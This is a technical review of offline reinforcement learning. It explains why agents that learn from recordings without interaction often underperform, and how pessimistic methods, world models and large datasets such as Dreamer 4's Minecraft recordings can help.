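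Even so, premise 3 separates uncorrected errors too sharply from missing information. The copy lacks information about the results of the actions it has come to overrate. Taking those actions would supply that information, but a recording of another agent taking them might too. The experiments show that data from a successful policy can be a poor basis for learning values, but they leave open whether the learner must collect the missing data itself.

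### Repetitions and later explanations

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) repeated both versions on Atari. It mainly studies rank, roughly the number of independent features that a network's last hidden layer represents. Some researchers had suspected that training on the same transitions many times lowers the rank and harms offline agents. Tandem agents reuse data exactly as much as their active partners but ended up with a lower rank, so reuse alone cannot be the cause of the lower rank. The difference in rank also seemed too small to explain the tandem agents' scores, which were catastrophically worse in most cases.

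In that study's experiments with a fork at 50 million frames, agents that then trained by regression on returns lost performance, but on most games they lost less than agents that used Q-learning. So bootstrapping makes the collapse worse, as Ostrovski and colleagues also believe, though the collapse can happen without it.

In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) independently found the effect while studying a different problem. They examined groups of ten agents that take turns acting and all learn from one buffer. Each member has as much data as an agent that trains alone, but generated only a tenth of it. Individual members did worse than an agent that had trained alone in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated robot tasks.

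To find out why, Lin and colleagues trained two agents on the same batches and let one of them act in 10% of episodes. That agent still fell far behind its partner, and in games where the gap was wide, the members of a group tended to do poorly too. The tandem effect therefore also appears in a method that people use to improve exploration. Larger buffers narrowed the groups' deficit in two of the robot tasks but did not consistently help on Atari. Having a variety of partners seems to have helped. Members of a group also produced only a tenth of their data, but they learned from nine different partners instead of one and outperformed the agent that acted in 10% of episodes.

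*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial explanation of the instability. In a typical Double-DQN agent, a single update on 32 transitions changes the highest-valued action in about 10% of all states. When more than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates such a change would take, their median answer was 1,000. Over a training run of about ten million updates, the highest-valued action in an average state changes about a million times.

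Most of this churn does not improve the policy. In Pong it continued at about 5% per update even after the agent had stopped improving. Schaul and colleagues also measured churn in forked agents, on five games with three runs each. It persisted when the data came from a fixed policy and when the targets were observed returns, but dropped sharply when only the last layer was trained. The tandem effect also persisted under the first two changes and was greatly reduced under the third.

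Churn can help an online agent. Schaul and colleagues removed deliberate random actions from Double-DQN, and it still learned well on a range of games because its changing preferences made it try different actions. When they also had it act with an older copy of its network that was updated only every 120,000 frames, performance often collapsed. A tandem agent's preferences presumably change just as fast as an active agent's, but only the active agent tries out its new preferences and records the results. This would also explain why agents learn so poorly from a frozen policy's data, since that policy's preferences no longer change.

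*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) extends the theory of churn and proposes a way to reduce it that improves learning. Running a forked experiment with that method would directly test whether less churn also shrinks the tandem effect.

According to *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023), values run away because raising the estimate for one action can also raise the network's output for extreme actions far from the data, and bootstrapping feeds those values back into the targets. The paper's remedy is layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs and limits how much the increase spreads to those actions. Because this mechanism depends on bootstrapping, it fits the dozen or so games with growing overestimates better than the collapse under regression.

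Ostrovski and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for that collapse, distribution shift, in which small errors in the network's output lead the agent to states unlike its training data. The damage happens when the agent is used, whereas runaway values build up during training. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) reports consistent results. In its tests, offline agents were often limited more by how researchers derived a policy from the learned values, or by how well the policy handled new states, than by the quality of the values.

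### How far the instability conjecture reaches

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture from the forked experiments that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution. The conjecture applies to training that continues indefinitely without strong regularisation (constraints that keep a network from fitting its data too freely) or other built-in assumptions. On this view, interaction is generally necessary to keep learning stable.

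The qualification about regularisation matters because most modern offline methods add constraints of this kind. Fujimoto and colleagues had already tested such a method, BCQ, using the same data that their ordinary offline agents had failed to learn from. BCQ restricts the agent to actions resembling those in the dataset. In every task, including the one in which both agents learned from a shared buffer, it matched or beat the agent that had collected the data, and its value estimates stayed stable. If a constraint can do this, interaction can stabilise an agent but is not generally required.

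Results on Atari were less favourable. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several offline methods on data from a single policy, and even those designed for fixed datasets failed to outperform that policy. Keeping an agent close to its data may prevent collapse without making the agent better than the policy that produced the data.

The condition that training continues indefinitely also leaves open whether an offline agent could do well by stopping in time. The obvious way to decide when to stop is to let the agent play and look at its score, but that is interaction. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* tested whether the network's rank or its number of inactive units could be used to choose between learning rates without interaction. Each measure worked only at some stages of training, and neither was reliable in general.

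The experiments also have limits. The basic effect has broad support across games, but the analysis of its causes relies mainly on four Atari games with five runs each, plus small control tasks. One Atari run took about four and a half days on a GPU. Nearly all the agents learned values with a variant of Q-learning and used no pessimism. Agents that train inside a world model are a different case, and Chen and colleagues found a tandem gap on some of their tasks. The largest buffer in the Atari tests held four million transitions, a small part of what an active agent produces in a full run, so these tests don't show what happens with much larger and more varied datasets.

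## Why learning a model of the world does not remove the problem

The offline learners in the tandem experiments estimated values directly from recordings. An agent with a world model first learns to predict what will happen after a given action, which looks much better suited to fixed data. The outcome doesn't depend on the task or on who took the action, so a recording of a robot bumping into a wall is as informative about walls as a recording of a success. The model learns to match observed outcomes, so training it involves no bootstrapped values and no search for the best action. This is close to ordinary supervised learning, where two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data usually end up about equally accurate.

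Inside a world model, the policy can try an action that it overrates, receive the predicted outcome and revise its estimate, much as an online agent would. This process can substitute for the missing interaction only to the extent that the model's predictions are accurate.

Suppose the world model of the three-cell maze predicts a 95% chance that the north door leads straight to the exit. In the simulated maze, going north is then worth 0.95 and going east 0.9, so a policy that practises there learns to go north. Its value estimates are right for the simulated maze, so more practice there would not reveal the mistake. Researchers call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reaches its goal faster by passing through a wall.

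### How DreamerV3 trains a policy

Chen and colleagues tested whether world models learn well offline with DreamerV3, an agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Its world model compresses each observation into a compact code, then predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. An actor network serves as the policy, and a critic network estimates the return that the actor will earn. The actor and critic train as follows:

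1. The program draws a recorded state from the replay buffer.
2. The actor chooses actions from there, and the world model predicts the results, for 16 steps.
3. The program combines the predicted rewards with the critic's estimates, which stand in for everything after the last step.
4. The actor becomes more likely to choose actions that did better than the critic estimated, and the critic's estimates move towards the new totals.

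Such short runs limit how far small prediction errors can build up, but the critic must estimate all the reward that comes after them. The discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 16 steps away still counts for 95% of an immediate one, and in a long task most of the return lies beyond the simulated run. The critic learns to estimate that part by bootstrapping, so the model's errors can spread back to states that the model predicts well.

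The states from which an agent starts practising in its model also matter. An online agent starts from states in its buffer, which fills up with states that its own policy reaches, while an offline agent starts from states that another policy reached.

### How accurate would the model have to be?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously and some are better than others, a model is not exploitable only if it ranks all policies in exactly their true order or gives them all the same value. This also holds among near-optimal policies. The theorem establishes that a misranked pair exists, but the difference between the two policies may be tiny, and training may never find the pair.

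A further theorem limits the damage. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Reality and the model cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each, in opposite directions, as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. With DreamerV3's discount factor, it is about 333, which is also the highest possible return. To rule out disagreements larger than a tenth of that return, δ must be about 0.0003. The model's probabilities could then be wrong by at most that amount, even in states that no recording contains.

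No learned model is likely to meet that standard. But the bound describes the worst case for problems with finitely many states, and most errors do far less harm. Experiments are needed to measure how much harm they do in practice.

### Three agents on 31 tasks

Chen and colleagues used 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (in which simulated bodies learn to run, reach or balance), eight robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, and five miniature Atari-like games from MinAtar. Some tasks supply camera images and others supply direct readings such as joint angles. They trained an active agent on each task for a million environment steps, with three random seeds.

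Two kinds of offline agent learned from the active agent's data, with the same architecture and settings. The one that Chen and colleagues label "Tandem" is a tandem agent, as in the Atari experiments. The one they label "Passive" is the full-buffer agent, which samples from the active agent's complete final dataset from the start. (Ostrovski and colleagues use "passive" for the tandem agent, which makes the two papers easy to misread side by side.)

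The active agents generally did better than both, though not on every task. The full-buffer result goes beyond the Atari experiments, where the offline learner never had more than a small part of its partner's history at once. Here it had all of the active agent's experience and still tended to do worse.

### Lost in a maze

In one of the control tasks, the point-mass maze, the agent steers a ball to a goal. The active agent soon settled on a few routes, so its data covered the rest of the maze thinly. Chen and colleagues divided the maze into cells, counted how often the dataset visited each cell, and looked up the counts along each trained agent's path in a test. The median count was 650 along the active agent's path, but only 54.5 and 37 along the two offline agents' paths.

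The active agent's path naturally runs through well-covered cells because its own policy produced the dataset. The offline agents had strayed into cells with little data, but most of those cells had some, with a median of 37 visits.

Chen and colleagues propose that such failures compound. A policy trained on wrong predictions takes a bad action in a familiar state, which brings it to an unfamiliar one. In DreamerV3, the policy receives only the world model's encoding of each observation. That encoding may be wrong in an unfamiliar state, so the next action is likely to be worse and to take the agent even further from familiar states. The cycle continues until the episode ends or the agent returns to a familiar state by chance.

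One test episode in the maze fits this account well. The ball turned away from the usual route while the model's prediction error was still low, so the policy's mistake came before the ball reached unfamiliar states. Prediction error then rose and the rewards stopped. At step 84, the picture decoded from the model's internal state showed the ball near the goal, but the ball was far away, in a region the data barely covered. In Cheetah Run, where a two-legged body learns to run, the agent tipped over during stretches of high prediction error, but Chen and colleagues could not easily identify a bad action that came first.

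### Is the model at fault, or the policy?

An offline agent could fail because its world model is worse than the active agent's, or because its policy goes wrong even with an equally good model. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues gave a tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step. Only its actor and critic were initialized and trained separately. In Hopper Hop, where the agent uses joint readings to make a one-legged body hop forwards, this almost closed the performance gap between the two agents. In the four-legged Quadruped task, with the same kind of input, a large gap remained.

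Chen and colleagues also gave a full-buffer agent the active agent's final world model and froze it. They saw no benefit, even though this model had trained on the most data.

The proposed explanation is that the active agent keeps testing the shared model. When its policy acts on a wrong prediction, the result enters the buffer and improves the next version of the model. A second policy trained in the same model benefits from that correction without acting in the environment itself, provided that it would have made a similar mistake. The benefit therefore varies by task. If there are many ways to move and the two policies come to favour different ones, the active agent mostly corrects parts of the model that matter little to the second policy. In a frozen model, an error that raises the predicted return is never corrected, so the policy can still find and exploit it late in training.

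The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the agent with the frozen model also drew its starting states from the full buffer, while the tandem agent used the active agent's batches. A model that changes at every step might also help because an error the policy can exploit in one version may be gone in the next, before the policy comes to depend on it. Chen and colleagues suggest cutting off the feedback midway through training as a further test. The forked experiments of Ostrovski and colleagues did roughly that to agents without a world model, and the agents' performance collapsed.

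Another experiment tested how different the two agents have to be before they diverge. Chen and colleagues set a tandem agent's initial weights to

w = (1 − α)·w_active + α·w_other

where w_other is an independent random set. At α = 0 the tandem agent starts as an exact copy of its partner. Even a small α eventually produced a large difference in score, although both agents trained on identical batches throughout. This suggests that training magnifies tiny differences until the partner's corrections no longer fit, but the result comes from a single seed. Full-buffer agents gained nothing from starting with the active agent's initial weights, presumably because their batches differ from the first update anyway.

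Finally, Chen and colleagues compared the critic's prediction with the discounted reward the agent then collected in seven tasks. Both offline agents kept predicting high returns in episodes that went badly, and their errors stayed well above the active agent's. Exploitation should produce this pattern, since the critic learns mainly from simulated runs in which the policy succeeds. However, the measure is rough because each actual return came from a single episode. In a robot-arm task called Pick-Place, even the active agent's error was larger than the return itself. In Quadruped Run from camera images, the full-buffer agent overestimated its returns without much apparent harm to its performance.

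### How much the experiments establish

Chen and colleagues detect unfamiliar states mostly by the world model's loss, which is its prediction error on the episodes an agent produces in tests. High loss generally went with poor scores, but either can occur without the other. Random events in a task raise the loss even in familiar states, and a policy may do the right thing by luck when the prediction is wrong.

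The loss can also be low when an agent plays badly. In the MinAtar game Freeway, where the agent has to cross a road through fast traffic, one version of the full-buffer agent scored poorly despite a low loss. Chen and colleagues suspect the loss stayed low because a collision sends the agent straight back to a familiar starting position, so it never spends long enough in unfamiliar states for the errors to add up.

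The evidence for the self-feeding cycle is partly correlational. Low reward, high loss and odd movements occur together in the episodes that Chen and colleagues examined step by step, but any of them could cause the others. A direct test would be to place the active agent in the states where the offline agents got lost. If it found its way out, the problem would be what the offline agents had learned, not that the states were especially hard.

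Overfitting probably explains some of the gap. In Pick-Place and another robot-arm task, Basketball, the full-buffer agent's score fell in the second half of training while its model's loss on test episodes rose. The model had apparently fitted its fixed dataset too closely. The problem was worse with direct readings than with images, perhaps because a large network can memorise small inputs more easily. New data would counteract this, but stopping training earlier or using a smaller network might too.

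In some tasks there was little or no lost performance to restore. Full-buffer agents sometimes learned faster than the active agent, as in Quadruped Run from images, because they had good trajectories from the first update while the active agent still had to discover them. In the MinAtar version of Space Invaders, the full-buffer agent converged faster and could already solve the task. A complete recording of another agent's learning can therefore be sufficient, or even an advantage.

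The most important gap in the design is that no agent was trained with pessimism, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues note is the usual response to model exploitation. Chen and colleagues instead took an algorithm built for online learning and switched off its data collection. Their experiments therefore show that ordinary DreamerV3 often suffers without corrective feedback, not that agents with world models in general need it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a later version, Dreamer 4, learned long tasks in Minecraft from offline data. Chen and colleagues' full-buffer agents recovered their scores when they could add some experience, but they also improved with more exploratory recordings, so better coverage can partly replace an agent's own corrections.

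### Policies that exploit learned simulators

More recent work shows exploitation as it happens by tracking a policy's results inside and outside its simulator. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) built a world model of a team battle game with ten heroes and 206 units in all. Kieto trained a policy only in this model, in episodes of 1,400 time steps, and then tested it in the actual game against a fixed opponent.

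In two training runs, the policy climbed to about 30 wins in 60 games, then repeatedly fell to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. None of Kieto's measurements inside the simulator revealed these drops. The simulated reward and four other measures had correlations with actual wins of at most 0.37 in absolute value. By contrast, kills and deaths in the actual game fell along with wins, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. The policy was learning to avoid fights. The simulator gave too much reward for gathering experience points in safety, and the training reward included a penalty for dying, so avoiding fights scored well in the simulator.

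The world model did well on the usual test, which used games like those in its training data. It predicted the right number of tower falls, and 71% of the predicted falls happened. On the policy's own games, it predicted 1.79 times the actual number of falls, and 29% of the predicted falls happened. Its predictions of the heroes' health 200 steps ahead were less accurate than assuming no change. After Kieto retrained the model on the policy's recent games, it predicted 1.16 times the actual number of falls, and 52% of the predicted falls happened.

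To measure the effect of this repair, Kieto froze both versions of the model and trained the same starting policy in each, with two seeds. The starting policy won 53% of its games. After forty updates, it won 49.0% when trained in the old model and 58.2% when trained in the retrained model. The difference of 9.2 points has a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 14.7. The frozen retrained model was useful, unlike the frozen model in Chen and colleagues' experiment, probably because its recent data came from earlier versions of the policy being trained.

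The same pattern appears in robotics. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained robot-arm policies inside a video-generating model and, in its main tests, used a conventional simulator in place of a real robot. The policy's success rate could keep rising in the video model while lagging behind in the test environment. Retraining the model on the updated policy's behaviour narrowed the gap.

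Jiang and colleagues also separated the kind of data from the amount, on two sets of ten tasks:

| Recordings used to train the video model | Average success of the resulting policy |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy, 1,000 from the updated policy | 82.5% |

A thousand more recordings of the old behaviour added 1.7 points, while the same number from the updated policy added 6.7. This supports the idea that model errors matter most in the states the current policy visits. But most of the total gain, 25.8 of 32.5 points, came from a model trained without any data from the improving policy.

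Models that learn mainly from successful demonstrations tend to predict success too often. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, replayed recorded actions from a real robot arm in their video model and checked whether it predicted the right outcome. After training on expert demonstrations, the model predicted success in 11 of 20 cases where the robot had actually failed. When they added the policy's own attempts, including failures, to the training data, this fell to one of 20. The model still recognised 26 of 30 real successes, down from 28. A policy trained in the first model would get credit for many failed grasps.

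*Rollback* (2026) measures how prediction errors grow during a curling task. In a frozen model, the error was 1.90 times as large in the last quarter of an episode as in the first. In a model updated with the policy's data, the ratio was 1.38. However, the comparison favors the updated model because the data used to adapt it included the test episodes.

Learned simulators sometimes predict real performance well. *WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between success rates in a learned simulator and on real robots, across six combinations of task and policy. But those policies had not yet trained in the simulator. A model can give accurate estimates for policies developed elsewhere and still give misleading ones for a policy that has been optimized over thousands of updates to score well in it. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns for a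 trained policy on one task, swinging a two-part pendulum upright. That agent plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so it has less opportunity to follow a wrong prediction far.

Other methods limit exploitation without having the policy collect more data. *HaWMPO* (2026) estimates how reliable each simulated run is and gives doubtful runs less weight in training. Bhamidipaty and colleagues repair the model itself, using judgements of which of two simulated runs is more physically realistic. With 1,600 such judgements, the share of correct predictions in ten-by-ten mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. However, a program with access to the true rules made these judgements, and the experiment did not test whether policies performed better with the repaired model.

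Kieto's experiments suggest that new data alone is not enough. In both runs that collapsed, the world model was training continuously on the policy's latest games. Removing the penalty for dying delayed the collapse by about ten updates. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy prevented it, in a comparison with one run per variant. The policy reached a 70.2% win rate with both changes and with the penalty's reference policy replaced whenever a new one did clearly better in the actual game.

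## Offline agents that succeed without interaction

Kieto prevented the collapses by penalising the policy for moving too far from its starting point. This is a form of pessimism, which means training an agent to avoid choices the data do not support. Chen and colleagues' agents and nearly all the tandem agents trained without pessimism. Offline agents that use it often perform well, and a few have outperformed all the behaviour in their datasets.

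### Marking down unrecorded actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added one term to the usual loss of Q-learning. For each recorded state s and action a, their method, CQL, minimises

α·[ log Σ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a) ] + ½·[ Q(s,a) − target ]²

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in s, and α sets the strength of the new term. The squared part is ordinary Q-learning. The logarithm in the first bracket is a smoothed version of the highest value in the state. Minimising it lowers the value of every action, and lowers the highest values most. Subtracting Q(s,a) pushes the recorded action's value back up, but an action that never occurs in the data is only pushed down.

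The recordings of the robot in cell B show that going east is worth 0.9. They never show it going north, which is worth 0, but the network estimates its value at 0.95. With α = 1, a step size of 0.1 and estimates that can move independently, the first update lowers the estimate for north to 0.899 and raises the one for east to 0.951, so the robot now goes east. Its estimate for north is still badly wrong. Later updates keep lowering that estimate, which passes the true value of 0 at the 29th update and keeps falling because the data contain nothing to stop it. The estimate for east overshoots to about 1.19 before drifting back towards 0.9. The recordings and all of these estimates would have been the same if the door had opened onto the exit instead of the stairs.

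Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the learned values do not overstate what the learned policy will earn on average. States with more data need a smaller α. The basic proof assumes that the recorded behaviour has some chance of taking every action, so it does not strictly cover the north door. Levine and colleagues note that, in practice, penalties of this type tend to make the estimates far too low.

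The results were still much better than those of ordinary algorithms. D4RL, a standard collection of recorded datasets, scores agents on a scale where random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On a dataset of mixed random and expert behaviour from a simulated two-legged walker, SAC without pessimism scored 0.8 and behaviour cloning 0.7. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues got 91.1 with CQL. Cloning copies the random half of the data along with the expert half, but a value function can assign higher values to the expert actions.

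### Charging for uncertainty

In a world model, training can instead charge the policy for going where the model's predictions are doubtful. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward in simulated runs with

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ·u(s,a)

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the price of uncertainty. They trained several networks on the same recordings, each of which predicts a range of possible next states. Their u is the widest spread that any of these networks predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent overview, describes u as the disagreement between the networks. Either measure should be high where data are thin.

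Suppose the model of the maze again predicts a 95% chance that the north door leads to the exit, which makes going north worth 0.95 and going east 0.9. Let u be 0.4 for the north door and 0.01 for each recorded move, with λ = 1. Subtracting λu lowers the value of going north to 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55. Going east takes two moves and is worth −0.01 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.881, so the robot goes east, even though the model still predicts a 95% chance that the north door leads to the exit.

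This protection depends on both λ and u. With λ below about 0.13, the robot would still go north. It would also go north if every network were confidently wrong, because a u of 0.02 would leave the door worth 0.93. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of u has no guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to choose. Researchers often choose such settings by testing the trained agents in the environment, so many "offline" scores depend on a little interaction.

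If u never understates the model's error and λ is large enough, the learned policy's true return is at least

return(π) − 2λ·U(π), for every policy π

where U(π) is the total discounted uncertainty that π would meet in the model. For the recorded behaviour, U should be small, so the agent should do about as well as its data or better. The bound also allows it to do something that nobody recorded, provided that the model predicts the results well.

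Yu and colleagues tested this with recordings of a simulated two-legged body learning to run. They changed the rewards to favor jumping as high as possible while running, then trained agents offline. Under the new rewards, the best recorded episode scored 1,809. MOPO averaged 4,017, the same method without the penalty averaged 2,971, and SAC averaged −3,588. The model's extrapolation was mostly good, and an agent that only avoided unfamiliar states would have missed the gain.

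The penalty can also lower performance. On a D4RL dataset that combined mediocre and expert hopping, MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 for the version without the penalty and 111.9 for behavior cloning.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the MOPO penalty to train policies for real robots. Agand and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Static Datasets*, use uncertainty mainly to filter simulated moves, discarding those that look unreliable and adding the rest to the training data. Their average score was higher than that of a similar method without simulated data on recordings of random behaviour (23.0 compared with 18.7), but lower on expert recordings (102.4 compared with 106.1). However, they trained the world model on all the datasets, including the expert ones, so some of the gain on random data may come from recordings that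 the other method did not have.

### Why large and varied recordings help

An agent needs less pessimism if its training data already includes most of the mistakes it is likely to make. In 2019, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi published every transition recorded while DQN agents learned to play 60 Atari games, about 50 million per run. Offline agents trained on all of this data, using newer variants of Q-learning without pessimism, outperformed the original DQN agents on most games.

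Differences in the data may explain why this result seems to contradict the tandem experiments. A complete run contains play by every version of the agent, from its first random moves to its final policy. If a new network overrates some action, an earlier version of the recorded agent has probably tried it. The tandem agents usually sampled from only the active agent's latest million transitions, by which point it had stopped making many of its early mistakes.

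Kumar, Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when there is less of this data. They gave offline agents 1% or 10% of the transitions from a whole run, which is about half a million or five million. Their Atari version of CQL is QR-DQN with the extra term, so the comparison isolates the effect of pessimism:

| Game | QR-DQN, 1% | CQL, 1% | QR-DQN, 10% | CQL, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −13.8 | 19.3 | 15.1 | 18.5 |
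| Breakout | 7.9 | 61.1 | 151.2 | 269.3 |
| Q*bert | 384 | 14,012 | 7,091 | 13,856 |
| Seaquest | 673 | 779 | 2,985 | 3,674 |
| Asterix | 166 | 592 | 189 | 156 |

In Pong, Q*bert and Asterix, a pessimistic agent, CQL, did better with 1% of the data than an ordinary agent did with 10%. In Breakout and Seaquest, the ordinary agent with 10% did better. More data did not always help CQL. Its score in Asterix fell from 592 with 1% of the data to 156 with 10%.

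The ordinary agents' poor scores with 1% of the data also show that variety alone was not enough. Those samples came from the whole run, but each situation appeared too rarely. Chen and colleagues' full-buffer agents similarly had a complete history, but it was only a million steps long.

In one respect, the Atari recordings support the value of interaction. They come from an agent that corrected its errors as it played, so an offline learner trained on them benefits from that agent's feedback. They show that a learner can do without its own interaction if it has enough data from another agent's.

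### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft diamond

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid players and did not act in the game during training. The agent sees only the screen. It starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and must gather wood, make tools, mine and smelt iron, and dig for diamonds with an iron pickaxe. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes on average, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

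Training had three phases:

1. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and actions. This is the world model.
2. The same network learned to predict the players' actions and rewards for 20 subtasks, such as mining iron ore. This gave it a cloned policy.
3. The policy practised inside the world model, starting from recorded situations, and learned from the predicted rewards.

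In the third phase, Hafner and colleagues froze the transformer and trained only two small components attached to it, one that picks actions and one that estimates values. They also kept a frozen copy of the cloned policy and penalised the new policy for diverging from it. This behavioural prior is a form of pessimism because it keeps the agent close to what people do. They froze the transformer largely to save compute, since training all of it brought small further gains.

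Two other choices probably limited exploitation of the model. The policy update used only whether a simulated run went better or worse than expected, not by how much, so one run with an implausibly good predicted outcome could not dominate it. While the cloned policy learned from recordings of successful subtasks, the world model trained only on an unselected sample of play, to avoid optimistic predictions. Guo and colleagues measured this kind of optimism in a model trained on expert demonstrations.

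Hafner and colleagues then ran 1,000 episodes of up to an hour each. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item. The other three agents are clones, which copy the players without practising in a world model. One started from scratch, one from Gemma 3 (a general model of images and text), and one from Dreamer 4's world model.

| Item | Dreamer 4 | Clone, world model | Clone, Gemma 3 | Clone, from scratch |
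|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 |
| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 |
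| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Practice in the world model made almost no difference to the early items, which the clone already obtained nearly every time. It raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the time successful episodes took to make one from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. So an agent can improve on a clone of its demonstrators by practising only in a learned simulator. The world model also helped before any practice began, because learning to predict video had given the network a useful representation of the game. A clone that started from the world model made iron pickaxes in 16.9% of episodes, compared with 0.6% for one trained from scratch.

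Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven of 1,000 episodes, and the clones found none. If Dreamer 4 and its clone were equally good, all seven successes would go to the same agent only about once in 64 times, so the difference looks real. Dreamer 4 is still far from mastering the task, since only about 2.4% of the roughly 290 episodes in which it made an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond. It also had help with planning, in the form of a prewritten list of which subtask to attempt next.

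That leaves plenty of room for interaction to help. The world model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and it sometimes gets the player's inventory wrong, so practice inside it could not teach the agent everything about a long search underground. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of corrective online data as a next step. They did not test Dreamer 4 with such data or without the behavioural prior, so the experiment does not show how much either matters.

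### Failure inside a perfect simulator

Errors in the world model do not seem to be the main problem, because a perfect model does not solve it. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the real simulator and left the rest of the method unchanged. Scores fell from between 88 and 115 to about 8 on three datasets of a walking body, and from above 100 to 17, 72 and 6 on three hopping datasets. They mostly held up only on a third body, HalfCheetah. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every MOPO-type penalty becomes zero, and the result applies to all methods that rely on such a penalty.

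The cause is that these methods train on short simulated runs that start from recorded states. In a corridor of five cells, for example, the recordings might cover cells 1 to 3 and each run might last two steps. A run from cell 3 can reach cell 4 and then cell 5, where it ends. Because no run continues from cell 5, its value is never updated, but the update for cell 4 uses that value as a target. If the network overrates cell 5, nothing corrects the error, which spreads back through the corridor and leads the policy to head for cell 5. Sims and colleagues call states like cell 5 edge-of-reach.

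Their evidence for this explanation is good. During training, the estimated values exploded. Errors in predicted rewards could have caused this only if the rewards had reached about 10⁸, but they stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional task, correcting the values of only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of the states the agent encountered, restored normal learning. Panahi and colleagues' more recent pinball experiment shows the same mechanism, with estimates diverging when training stopped updating the states used as targets.

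To fix this, Sims and colleagues train several value networks and use the lowest of their estimates as the target. The networks disagree most about states whose values they have never updated, so those states get low values. On one of the walking datasets, this method scored 86.3 with the learned model and 101.2 with the perfect one. The older penalties apparently worked because model uncertainty also tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states lie.

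DreamerV3 also practises in short runs from stored states, so edge-of-reach errors may account for some of the overestimated returns that Chen and colleagues found. An online agent would usually escape this problem because it visits the states it overrates, which then enter its buffer and become starting points for later runs. Interaction therefore helps by extending the set of starting states, even if the world model needs no correction. Sims and colleagues point out, though, that models of these benchmark tasks are unusually accurate. In Kieto's battle game, by contrast, the model's predictions were wrong.

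### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

An offline agent can score well even if its value estimates are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. For many of these agents, they replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several datasets, the agents trained with these false rewards still performed well. Some hopping agents outperformed both cloning and the policy that collected the data, and a few did better than agents trained with the true rewards.

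Li and colleagues attribute this to the combination of pessimism and biased data. Pessimism assigns low value to actions that lead outside the recorded states, even many steps later. Each recording of the hopping body ends when the body falls, so the agent can stay among recorded states for long only by continuing to hop. They call this tendency a survival instinct. Cloning lacks it because cloning copies actions that are common in the data, and those actions can still lead to a fall several steps later.

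The effect weakened or disappeared when the data lacked this bias. In HalfCheetah, where all recordings have the same length, agents trained with wrong rewards at best roughly matched the recorded behaviour in most cases. These agents also did worse than agents trained with true rewards on datasets from many different policies, which contain examples of many ways to survive, including bad ones.

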